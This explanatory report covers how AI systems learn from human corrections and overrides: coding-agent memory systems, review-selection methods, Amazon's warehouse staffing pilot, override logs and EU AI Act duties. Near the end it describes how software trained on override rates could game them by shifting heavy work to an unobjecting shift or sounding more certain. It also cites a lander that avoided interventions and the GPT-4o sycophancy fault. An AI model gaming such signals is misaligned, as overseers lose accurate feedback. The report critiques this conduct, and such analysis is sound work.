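Lu and colleagues also look for gaps in a task's scoring criteria before using the task. The task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to earn a passing score with a bad solution. If the bad solution passes, the criteria are missing something. The author then writes a good solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the criteria are too rigid.

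Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* on 27 October 2026. It draws tasks from more projects, adds security and performance work, and sets stricter requirements for correctness and design. The reference solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1. The table gives the scores at launch.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
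| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

These figures do not measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A change that passes every blocker can score less than 100%, so a model that averages 45.5% passed all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. The fall in scores from version 1.1 to 2.0 also reflects both stricter criteria and larger tasks.

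### Corrections that agents repeat

Criteria like these describe what a project's maintainers want from every contributor. Individual developers also correct agents while working with them. A developer may complain that the agent left debugging files behind, watch it delete them, and find more of them after the next task.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens in *TellOnce*. They collected 32 long transcripts of one real user's work with coding agents over about two months, and found 142 cases in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these cases into new tasks, with 29 checks of whether the agent followed the user's preferences, and used the other 123 as feedback that an agent could draw on. They tested six models on the tasks under five conditions.

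| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Memories of earlier corrections, retrieved by a program called Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions, and a check on whether the agent had followed them | 70.1% |

Zhou and colleagues call it the access–compliance gap when an agent has the feedback available and still repeats the behaviour. Removing irrelevant rules made almost no difference, so the length of the rule list explains little of the gap. Some agents repeated a rule in their plans but didn't follow it, while others recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. The percentages may not apply to other people, since they come from one user and from preferences that had caused repeated trouble.

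### How TellOnce stores and checks a correction

TellOnce is the system that Zhou and colleagues built to close this gap. It leaves the underlying model unchanged and works in six steps.

1. **Detect a correction.** A language model reads each message from the user and looks for anything that might be a lasting correction. When uncertain, it assumes there is one.
2. **Interpret it.** The system reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what they still accept. It must support its reading with exact quotations from the user.
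3. **Decide how far it applies.** An instruction for one task doesn't become a stored rule. A lasting correction may apply to one project or to all of the user's work. If the scope remains unclear, the system stores nothing.
4. **Compare it with existing rules.** The correction may repeat, revise or replace an earlier rule, or add an exception to it. The system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.
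5. **Prepare a check.** Ordinary code can check a word limit, but a language model has to judge whether a comment still explains why a workaround is necessary. The system writes between three and nine test cases, and a separate call to a model labels them without seeing the expected answers. If the labels or the results of the check disagree with those answers, the system revises the check or leaves the rule as written guidance.
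6. **Apply it in later work.** The system shows the agent the relevant rules. It can check an action before the agent takes it, a file after the agent writes it, and a reply before the user sees it. If it finds a violation, it can block the action or ask for a revision.

The main experiments used simulated users, each with a hidden profile of preferences, who corrected the agent during a learning phase. Zhou and colleagues then froze the stored rules and gave the agent new tasks without corrections. ClawArena tests agents on changing information, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning trips, so neither result is mainly about code. The table gives the percentage of responses that violated at least one preference. PGMem, another memory system, was the best of the rival methods.

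| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
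| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

For the two GPT models, most of the improvement came from turning corrections into clear rules and showing the agent the right ones. The checks reduced violations by another 15 or 16 points on ClawArena and by less than 3 on MemoryArena. Task scores stayed about the same.

A separate experiment used coding tasks and a simulated user who pointed out problems with the solution. After GPT-5.6 Sol had learned from 60 tasks, its first attempts at 49 new ones scored 38.6, compared with 37.0 without memory. After further feedback on the new tasks, it scored 68.2 with memory and 62.8 without. Memory raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 1.8 points on first attempts but by only 0.6 after the further feedback.

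### Three rules that fit one correction

Deciding how far a correction applies is probably the hardest of these steps. Suppose an agent adds an outside software package to format a date, and the developer writes, "Don't add a dependency for this." A dependency is a package that the project relies on and has to keep up to date. At least three rules fit the message:

- **Narrow:** add no package in this change.
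- **Middle:** in this project, add no package for something that a few lines of code can do.
- **Broad:** never add a package to any project.

All three give the same answer for the date, but they differ on later tasks.

| Later task | Narrow rule | Middle rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format a price in the same project | Package allowed | No package | No package |
| Encrypt files in the same project | Package allowed | Package allowed | No package |
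| Format a date in another project | Package allowed | Package allowed | No package |

Encryption is easy to get wrong, so an agent that follows the broad rule and writes its own encryption code creates a security risk. The developer's original objection was reasonable, but here they would almost certainly prefer a well-tested package.

In a similar example, Zhou and colleagues treat "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" as temporary and "in this project, do not add new dependencies" as a lasting rule. The developer's message is less explicit than either. TellOnce could reasonably store nothing, and a developer who meant the middle rule would then have to repeat the correction.

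When a developer rejects a package that a coding agent added, the agent has reason to be cautious about inferring a rule against all packages. If the rule it infers is too narrow, it will soon add another package, and the developer's second objection will expose the mistake. If the rule is too broad, the agent stops proposing packages, so the developer never gets to accept one and may not notice that the agent has written its own encryption code instead. The agent could avoid both problems by asking whether the objection applies to the whole project. If it doesn't ask, it can still learn from what the developer accepts, since later approval of an encryption package would rule out the broad rule.

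### Learning from the work before and after a correction

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages from real coding conversations in *LiveAsset*. In 135 of them (41%), the user pointed out a problem without stating the result they wanted. For example, a developer might write only, "This is a lot of machinery for a date."

LiveAsset learns from the agent's original work, the correction, and the revised work together. If the first version added a package to handle a date and the second used four lines of code, comparing them suggests what the complaint was about. From this the system infers an "intent", which has three parts: an explanation of the context and why the user cares, a list of requirements the agent can check, and a list of facts the user has given about their situation. In the date example, the explanation could be that the developer doesn't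 want to maintain a package for a trivial job. The agent could then see that the objection doesn't extend to a package for encryption.

When a new request arrives, LiveAsset selects the intents from similar situations and shows them to the agent. Before the user sees a reply, a checker marks each requirement as met, unmet or not applicable. If any is unmet, the agent revises its work until every applicable requirement is met or a revision brings no improvement.

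Liu and colleagues tested the system with simulated users, mostly on tasks such as writing reports, shopping and booking travel. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-6 Luna. In the first three tests, the agent repeated a task on which it had already received corrections, and in the last two it faced changed tasks.

| Test | No earlier feedback | Full record of earlier conversations | TellOnce | LiveAsset |
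|---|---|---|---|---|
| π-Bench, same tasks | 21.8 | 80.1 | 73.8 | 92.5 |
| PERMA, same tasks | 13.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 95.4 |
| Vita, same tasks | 22.8 | 78.9 | 72.8 | 89.8 |
| PAST-Bench, changed tasks | 64.1 | 93.3 | 74.9 | 95.6 |
| SkillEvolBench, changed tasks | 81.5 | 85.7 | 80.6 | 86.1 |

The changed tasks better test whether a system has learned the right lesson, and on those LiveAsset did only slightly better than giving the agent the full record. With another model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the full record scored 95.7 on PAST-Bench, compared with 86.6 for LiveAsset. On SkillEvolBench, TellOnce scored slightly below an agent with no feedback, so stored rules don't always help when the task changes.

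The explanations seem to matter. When Liu and colleagues removed only the explanations, the share of requirements the agent met on repeated tasks fell by 3.4 to 13.7 points. This supports storing the reason for a correction along with the rule.

A system's final result can also pass the system's own checks without meeting every requirement. In repeated runs on π-Bench with GPT-6 Luna, 19 of TellOnce's 40 final results passed its own checks but failed to meet at least one requirement by the benchmark's standard, compared with 4 of 40 for LiveAsset. The simulated users could see the benchmarks' scoring criteria, so their corrections probably matched what the tests measured more closely than a real person's would.

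### Finding mistakes that nobody corrected

Both systems learn only when a user objects. A developer in a hurry may quietly fix the code or never notice the fault. A company could ask experts to review the agent's answers, but the experts would spend much of their time confirming good ones.

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, study how to choose which answers to review. They call the reviewer an editor, who may be a person or a more expensive AI system, and who either confirms an answer or changes it. The aim is to miss as few necessary edits as possible within a budget, while limiting the share of reviewed answers that the editor merely confirms. They prove that the best policy is to send an answer to the editor if

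η > α + β × c

Here η is the probability that the editor would change the answer, and c is the effort of reviewing it. The policy's overall selectivity is set by α, while β makes it more selective about reviews that take more effort. If α = 0.3, β = 0.02 and c is in minutes, an answer that takes 5 minutes to review needs η above 0.4, and one that takes 20 minutes needs η above 0.7.

In practice nobody knows η, so their method, EDIT, estimates it from earlier edits. It also adjusts α after each batch:

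new α = old α + γ × (share of reviewed answers that the editor confirmed − target share)

If the update would make α negative, the method sets α to zero. If γ is 0.1, the target is 50%, and the editor confirms four of five answers, α rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03, and the method becomes slightly more selective. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the average confirmation rate can't exceed the target by more than (1 + γ) / (γ × number of batches). After 250 batches with γ = 0.1, this limit is 4.4 percentage points.

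There is no such guarantee for missed edits, because nobody sees what the editor would have done with the answers the method skipped. The same problem arose with families no social worker visited. A method that learns from past edits may keep finding familiar faults and overlook new kinds, so a company would also need to review some answers at random.

The experiments used questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and involved no users or code. An answer counted as needing an edit if the benchmark marked it wrong. A person who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 96.5% of them. EDIT generally missed fewer necessary edits than a language model that directly chose which answers to review. But only wrong answers counted as needing edits, so the results don't show whether EDIT would find work that is correct but not what the user wants.

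### Storing rules or retraining the model

Mirrokni and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the resulting edits to train later models, though they test only how to find those edits. TellOnce and LiveAsset leave the model unchanged and store rules instead. Like a residual reward, a stored rule stays separate from the original objective, so a person can read, change or delete it. It also affects only the user or project it belongs to. But a system has to select and check the rules every time, and agents still break many of them.

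Retraining on users' choices could make the new behaviour the model's default, even for people who have never complained. But the model also learns whatever else those choices reflect, as the reward model trained on LMArena's votes learned users' dislike of refusals. Similarly, if a company's lawyers object to a package's licence and a developer deletes the package from an agent's code, a model trained on that edit may learn to avoid packages in general.

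Training therefore suits faults that nearly every maintainer would object to, such as the inadequate tests in all four passing changes that METR reviewed in 2025. Stored rules are better for choices that differ between projects. Training on code quality also requires a way to score it automatically, and METR leaves open whether a language model's judgment is good enough to serve as a reward.

### Conflicting users and changing preferences

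Two developers on one project may give an agent opposite corrections, for example if one wants fewer packages and the other prefers any well-tested package to code the team must maintain. The studies of TellOnce didn't test this, because the real transcripts came from one person and each simulated user had a separate set of rules. METR's study also can't show how often maintainers disagree about the same change, since only one project had two maintainers in the study and METR divided the changes between them.

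A software project usually has someone who can settle disagreements about what a coding agent should do, whereas raters who disagree about a chatbot's answers do not. A maintainer can decide the policy on packages and put it in the project's written guidelines, which every agent receives. Preferences that affect only one developer, such as how much explanation they want with each change, can stay in that developer's own rules.

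Preferences also change over time. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between "be detailed this time", which leaves a stored preference for short answers in place, and "from now on, be more detailed", which replaces it. They tested such updates mainly in controlled trials of individual parts of the system, not over months of work with a user who keeps changing their mind.

TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it, but people often stop caring about something without saying so. A ban on new packages could therefore stay in force after the reason for it is gone, much as the supermarket's ordering rule would keep moving deliveries after the chain had hired a night crew. If the system also stored the reason, for example that the project had nobody to keep packages up to date, the agent could ask whether that was still true before writing its own encryption code.

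## What to record about an override, and how to sort the records

Developers often explain in writing why they correct a coding agent. In other settings, people may override software without recording why, and others have to guess the reasons. Amazon faced this problem in 2026 with software that recommends where warehouse staff should work.

### Amazon's staffing pilot

In July 2026, Business Insider reported that some Amazon warehouse managers kept bypassing the software or asking engineers to turn it off. One of the tools, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing every few minutes and recommends moving people from overstaffed areas to busier ones. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), Amazon projected in internal documents that the tool could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year.

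IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report, gives the managers' complaints in more detail. The managers wrote that the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume and took people away from urgent work. One said these moves kept packages circulating through the building when they should have been processed the first time.

Another manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who was tall and heavy, was "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who was small and 67. If Henrietta is slower, the software overestimates how much work she will get done, and its forecast needs fixing. If the manager is instead worried that the job will injure her, the forecast may be right, but the objective may lack a term for physical strain.

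Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect those areas' productivity, a reason Amazon would be less willing to adopt. Amazon's documents also describe warehouses that overstaffed, edited time records to hide hours, or used loopholes in the rules.

One internal document concluded that recommendations alone were not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. Another argued that nobody could truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. A planning document called hard enforcement "the end goal for 2026".

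Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the planning document was early and did not describe the current system. It also said the messages came from only a few managers, in a channel meant for feedback on the pilot. That is a good reason not to assume the complaints were common, but it doesn't show they were mistaken.

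### Enforcing a few recommendations at random

The measurement argument has some merit. If managers reject the moves they expect to go badly, the moves they carry out are a favourable sample, and nobody learns how the others would have turned out. Courts likewise can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Amazon could still check some of the software's predictions without enforcing its recommendations. For example, it could check a forecast that fewer packages will arrive over the next two hours, regardless of where people are working. Only predictions about the effect of moving people require someone to move them. Enforcing every recommendation would test those predictions, but Amazon could then no longer find out whether the managers' own choices were better.

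Enforcing a small random share would allow both comparisons:

1. The manager sees a recommendation and enters the change they want to make. They can mark a move as dangerous, which exempts it from the trial.
2. In a random 5% of the remaining cases, the software blocks the override and carries out its recommendation.
3. An analyst compares what happened after the blocked overrides with what happened after the allowed ones.

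Suppose managers request 4,000 overrides in a month, so that the software blocks 200 and allows 3,800. The hour after an allowed override costs the warehouse $420 on average, and the hour after a blocked one costs $450. If these costs have a standard deviation of $200, the standard error of the difference is

√(200² / 200 + 200² / 3,800) ≈ $14.5

The overrides therefore save about $30 each, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly $2 to $58. A month of data would be enough to suggest that the managers are improving on the software, but not to estimate precisely by how much.

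Amazon would need to count delays and injuries separately from labour. If blocking overrides saves hours but injuries rise, the managers were protecting something that a count of hours omits. If only the hours change, the managers were probably just keeping more staff than they needed.

Moving one person affects at least two areas, so a blocked override in packing could change the results in loading. Amazon could avoid this by randomising whole shifts, but it would then need more data because each shift would count as one observation.

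### The fields of an override log

An override log records each override with enough context to work out later why the person made it. The table shows what one record could contain if the software recommended moving Henrietta from packing to loading.

| Field | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, with the data behind it | Move Henrietta to loading at 14:10, because loading has a backlog | Finding out whether the manager knew something the software didn't |
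| Predicted outcomes | With the move, the backlog clears by 15:00; without it, by 15:30 | Separating a bad forecast from a difference in aims |
| Alternatives shown | Accept or reject; no other worker offered | Working out what the manager was choosing between |
| Person's action | Rejected; nobody moved | Comparing overrides with acceptances |
| Stated reason | "Too much lifting for her" | Deciding which explanation to check first |
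| Later outcome | Backlog cleared at 15:40; no injuries | Checking both the forecast and the manager's judgment |

The software should ask people to explain an override in their own words when they make it, since hospitals learned more from typed comments than from menu choices. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked colleagues to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager turned it off within minutes. Unless somebody went back for the explanation, a log of that exchange would show a very strong objection but not the reason for it.

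Acceptances need the same fields, and it helps to record what the person thought before seeing the recommendation. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded this for 1,300 assessments of ear images. The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of them, and in 395 of those the clinician then accepted the AI's answer. In a log of only final decisions, these 395 changes of mind would look the same as the 801 cases in which the clinician had agreed with the AI from the start.

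When the clinicians changed their minds, their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the 395 cases, compared with 31.7% of the 104 cases in which they rejected the AI's answer. Professors and senior residents were right in 25 of their 56 rejections, but junior residents were right in only 8 of 48, so a log should also record how experienced each person is.

People may leave out their real reasons if they expect the log to count against them. Amazon has begun to track manual changes more closely as it moves towards enforcement. A manager who fears a bad review may accept a poor recommendation, and a judge who fears blame for releasing someone may do the same. Storing a code instead of the person's name, and keeping the log out of performance reviews, would reduce this risk.

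### Options the person never considered

Without the field that lists the alternatives, a program can draw badly wrong conclusions. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes that the shopper compared the two, and infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

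The error comes from the sum in the formula for Boltzmann rationality:

P(a person picks option c) = e^(β × value of c) / (sum of e^(β × value) over all the options)

The robot has to decide which options to include in the sum. Suppose it starts by treating two kinds of shopper as equally likely. A thrifty shopper values the plain pack at 3 and the flashy one at 1, and a shopper who likes flashy packaging has the opposite values. With β = 1 and both packs in the sum, the thrifty shopper buys the flashy pack 12% of the time and the other shopper buys it 88% of the time. After seeing one purchase of the flashy pack, the robot puts the probability that the shopper likes flashy packaging at 88%. If the shopper noticed only the flashy pack and the sum includes only that pack, both kinds of shopper are certain to buy it, and the probability stays at 50%.

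Freedman and colleagues call this choice set misspecification. They simulated a robot that learned from a person's route across a map with lava. They measured the effects as regret, which here means how much worse the robot did than one given the set of routes the person had actually considered.

When the best route was on both lists, the robot tended to be overconfident if its list left out routes the person had considered, and underconfident if its list included routes they hadn't. The average effects on regret were 0.04 and −0.04, respectively. In the worst class, each list had routes the other lacked, and only the robot's had the best route. Regret in that class averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in one run.

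In the worst case, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. The person had only two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model of the available options also included shorter routes with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred a long route through lava.

An analyst could make the same mistake about the manager who rejected Henrietta's move. The screen offered only Henrietta, and the manager may have wanted to send Henry but had no way to do it. If the analyst assumes that the manager could have sent Henry, the decision to leave loading short of staff looks like indifference to the backlog.

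Recording what was on the screen only partly solves the problem, because a person may overlook an option that was there, like the cheap peanuts on the shelf. The log can also record which options the person opened, or the software can occasionally ask which ones they considered. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots could check their list of options with the person in a similar way. They also suggest that a list that is too long is usually safer than one that is too short, though the peanut example shows that a long list can also mislead.

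### Sorting the records

A company can then sort its overrides by ruling out explanations that leave the objective unchanged:

1. Compare the software's predictions with what happened.
2. Test whether people had private information.
3. Show each person the record and ask what they would do now.
4. Find out whether other people would make the same decision.
5. Propose a term that would explain the overrides that remain.
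6. Test the term on overrides that nobody used to develop it.
7. Have someone accountable approve or reject it.

To compare the forecast with outcomes, an analyst can correct the forecast and rerun the software. Suppose the log shows that moves like Henrietta's clear a backlog 30 minutes later than predicted. If the software no longer recommends the move with the correct figure, the override gives no reason to change the objective. The outcome data can also be incomplete, like the sales figures from the supermarkets whose shelves were empty for part of the day.

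### A test for private information

Comparing people's accuracy with the software's is a poor way to look for private information, since somebody can have a valuable fact and still make worse predictions overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that avoids this problem. It asks whether a person's decision helps to predict the outcome once one knows everything in the software's data. The hypothesis that it does not is

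Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the person's decision or prediction, X is the recorded data, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases with identical or nearly identical data.
2. Count the errors in the person's actual decisions.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and calculate how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

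If the person used only the recorded data, swapping their decisions between cases with identical records should not change the results on average. If the shuffled decisions almost never do as well as the original ones, the person probably had information that wasn't recorded.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whom to admit, and the researchers compared their decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. They counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was discharged at first and had to return.

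On accuracy alone, the score looked better than the doctors. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% met the standard for admission, and 55% of their decisions were right. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and included 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

The doctors nevertheless knew something that the score did not include. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair could change the number of errors only if the doctors had admitted just one of the two patients and just one had needed admission. There were 44 such pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42, whereas guessing would have been right in about 22. The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding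 more likely and are not part of the score. In that case, the right repair would be to add blood thinner use to the data and leave the objective unchanged.

The test treats accuracy as the only aim, so a doctor who admits a patient because nobody can look after them at home will appear to have made an error. It also ignores the possibility that a decision changes the outcome. This was a smaller problem in the hospitals, where a different specialist usually decided on treatment after admission, but a warehouse manager who keeps Henrietta at packing may prevent the injury the manager foresaw.

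Random enforcement would help here too. When the trial blocks an override, the software moves the worker despite the manager's objection. An analyst can pair that move with an accepted one that has the same data, so that the only recorded difference is the objection. If the moves that managers objected to clear less of the backlog, the managers had private information about the work. If those moves cause more injuries, the managers also had private information about the danger, and the objective may lack a term for it.

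### Asking again

The remaining overrides go back to the people who made them, along with the predictions, the outcome and the reason they gave. This works like showing the dispatcher the measured travel times. A manager who would still keep Henrietta at packing after seeing these records probably has an aim that the objective omits.

Evidence doesn't always correct a false belief, however. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had classified as highly or weakly sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this. A manager may likewise repeat a view the record contradicts, or defer to software that was wrong. Showing the manager many similar cases together, some without the software's recommendation, would make both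 errors less likely.

Other managers can then judge the same records without seeing the original decision. If they reach the same decision, one person's habit is an unlikely explanation for it, as it was for the child-abuse hotline, but they may agree because they share a mistake or an incentive. For example, all managers who want to protect their own area's productivity have a reason to refuse to give up staff. The reviewers should include people who gain nothing from extra staff, such as the company's safety officers.

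### Testing and approving a new term

If the remaining overrides mostly involve heavy lifting, the company could propose the objective

cost = labour + delay + w × (weight lifted beyond a safe limit)

and estimate w from the overrides and acceptances of the first few months. It should then test the new objective on later records, preferably from managers whose decisions played no part in the estimate.

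Suppose there are 1,000 of these records, of which 120 are overrides. The new objective conflicts with the software's recommendation in 110 cases. Managers overrode the recommendation in 66 of those cases, so the objective accounts for 55% of the overrides. It also conflicts with 44 of the 880 recommendations that managers accepted. A random sample of 110 records would include only about 13 overrides, so the objective captures something real about the managers' decisions. The other 54 overrides need a different explanation.

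A new objective can predict overrides without improving the work. For example, a rule that cut orders after every stockout would have predicted some of the supermarket employees' mistakes. To test whether the new objective improves the work, the company could use it in a random half of shifts and compare injuries, delays and labour costs with those in the other half.

Someone also has to decide whether the company should have this aim and how much it is willing to spend on it. A term based on age might predict the overrides as well as one based on lifting, but it would treat an older worker who can do the job the same as one who can't. The person who approves the term should be responsible for injuries as well as labour costs, and should record their reasons and a review date. If the company buys lifting equipment, the term may no longer be necessary.

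### Why silence is not approval

Even a careful log can mislead if analysts treat every acceptance as approval. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice when an AI system begins to fail. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but its accuracy in the experiment was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0% on each later set of ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, another sign that something was wrong.

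Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every wrong answer agreed with the AI. A log would therefore have recorded about 42% of the AI's recommendations in that block as accepted, although none of them was correct. Afterwards, only six participants reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

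Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy did not decline, so they could still tell the sounds apart, but their confidence in these first answers fell. Answering first did not protect them from bad advice. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were right, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. Asking people for their own answer first therefore helps show what a recommendation changed, but it may not help them resist a bad one.

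The experiment took place in a laboratory, with no patient to examine, and the AI always got worse in the same order. The exact percentages may not apply to a hospital, where a fault could be subtler and doctors have less time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor such systems themselves, since they can see patterns across many patients. For an override log, this means having independent reviewers check a random sample of acceptances and recording their answers separately.

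### Large changes and private information

The size of an override can also mislead. One might expect people to change a recommendation most when they know most, but Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found evidence of a simpler habit. People tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight every time:

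final forecast = w × (algorithm's forecast) + (1 − w) × (own forecast)

Suppose a shop's software predicts sales of 100 sandwiches on both Monday and Tuesday, and the manager enters the average of the software's forecast and their own. On Monday, the manager has just taken an order for 40 extra sandwiches, so they forecast 140 and enter 120. On Tuesday, they have only a hunch that sales will be 140, and again enter 120. The log records an increase of 20 on both days, but the manager should have added 40 on Monday and, if the hunch is worth nothing, left Tuesday's forecast alone.

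Balakrishnan and colleagues call this naive advice weighting. In an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined them. In a third, an intervention meant to have people adjust the forecast only for their private information, instead of averaging, reduced error by 34%.

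The log could show the facts behind each forecast, followed by a box for answering the question "What do you know that isn't on this list, and how much difference will it make?" On Monday the manager would enter the order and the number 40. On Tuesday the manager would leave the box empty, and the analyst would know not to treat the change as based on private information.

### Rewarding a low override rate

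Amazon's measures of success for 2026 include fewer manual changes to staffing, according to IT之家. The number could fall because the recommendations improve, but also because the software blocks overrides or managers give up objecting. Participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study left many bad recommendations unchallenged even though they faced no penalty for speaking up.

The problem is worse if a company uses the override rate to train the software. The moon lander that learned only to avoid interventions stayed in the air. A staffing program could similarly learn to propose plans that save little work but draw few objections, even if the managers' objections to better plans are mistaken.

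The program could also learn to put problems where nobody will object to them. If the day manager rejects plans with too much lifting and the night manager accepts everything, moving the heavy work to the night shift lowers the override rate without reducing the overall strain on workers. A program that writes its own explanations could get more plans accepted by sounding more certain. The GPT-4o update had a similar fault because one of its training signals rewarded answers that users liked. Business Insider's findings, as IT之家 and Shopifreaks describe them, do not suggest that Amazon trains its software this way.

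An override rate is useful mainly for deciding where to look. If the rate falls and reviewers find fewer faults in a random sample of accepted plans, the software is probably improving. If the rate falls but reviewers find as many faults as before, people have only become less likely to object.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets rules for logging and overriding high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in employment. Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use.

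Under Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the output or to override it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

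None of the three articles expressly requires anyone to record why they overrode a recommendation. An employer could therefore comply with them and still be unable to tell from its log whether an override came from a missing term, private information or a mistake.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and, according to the National Law Review, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

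Amazon's pilot is in the United States, so the Act does not govern it. In a European warehouse whose staffing software counted as high-risk, hard enforcement would be difficult to reconcile with Article 14, and even blocking a random 5% of overrides could be a problem. The warehouse could instead ask managers to reconsider a random share of their overrides, and let them go ahead if they still want to. Comparing the cases where managers were asked with those where they weren't would still measure the effect of overriding, if the request changed enough decisions.

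The six-month minimum may also be too short for sorting overrides. A warehouse that deleted its records after six months would lose those from one December peak before it could test a new term on the next.
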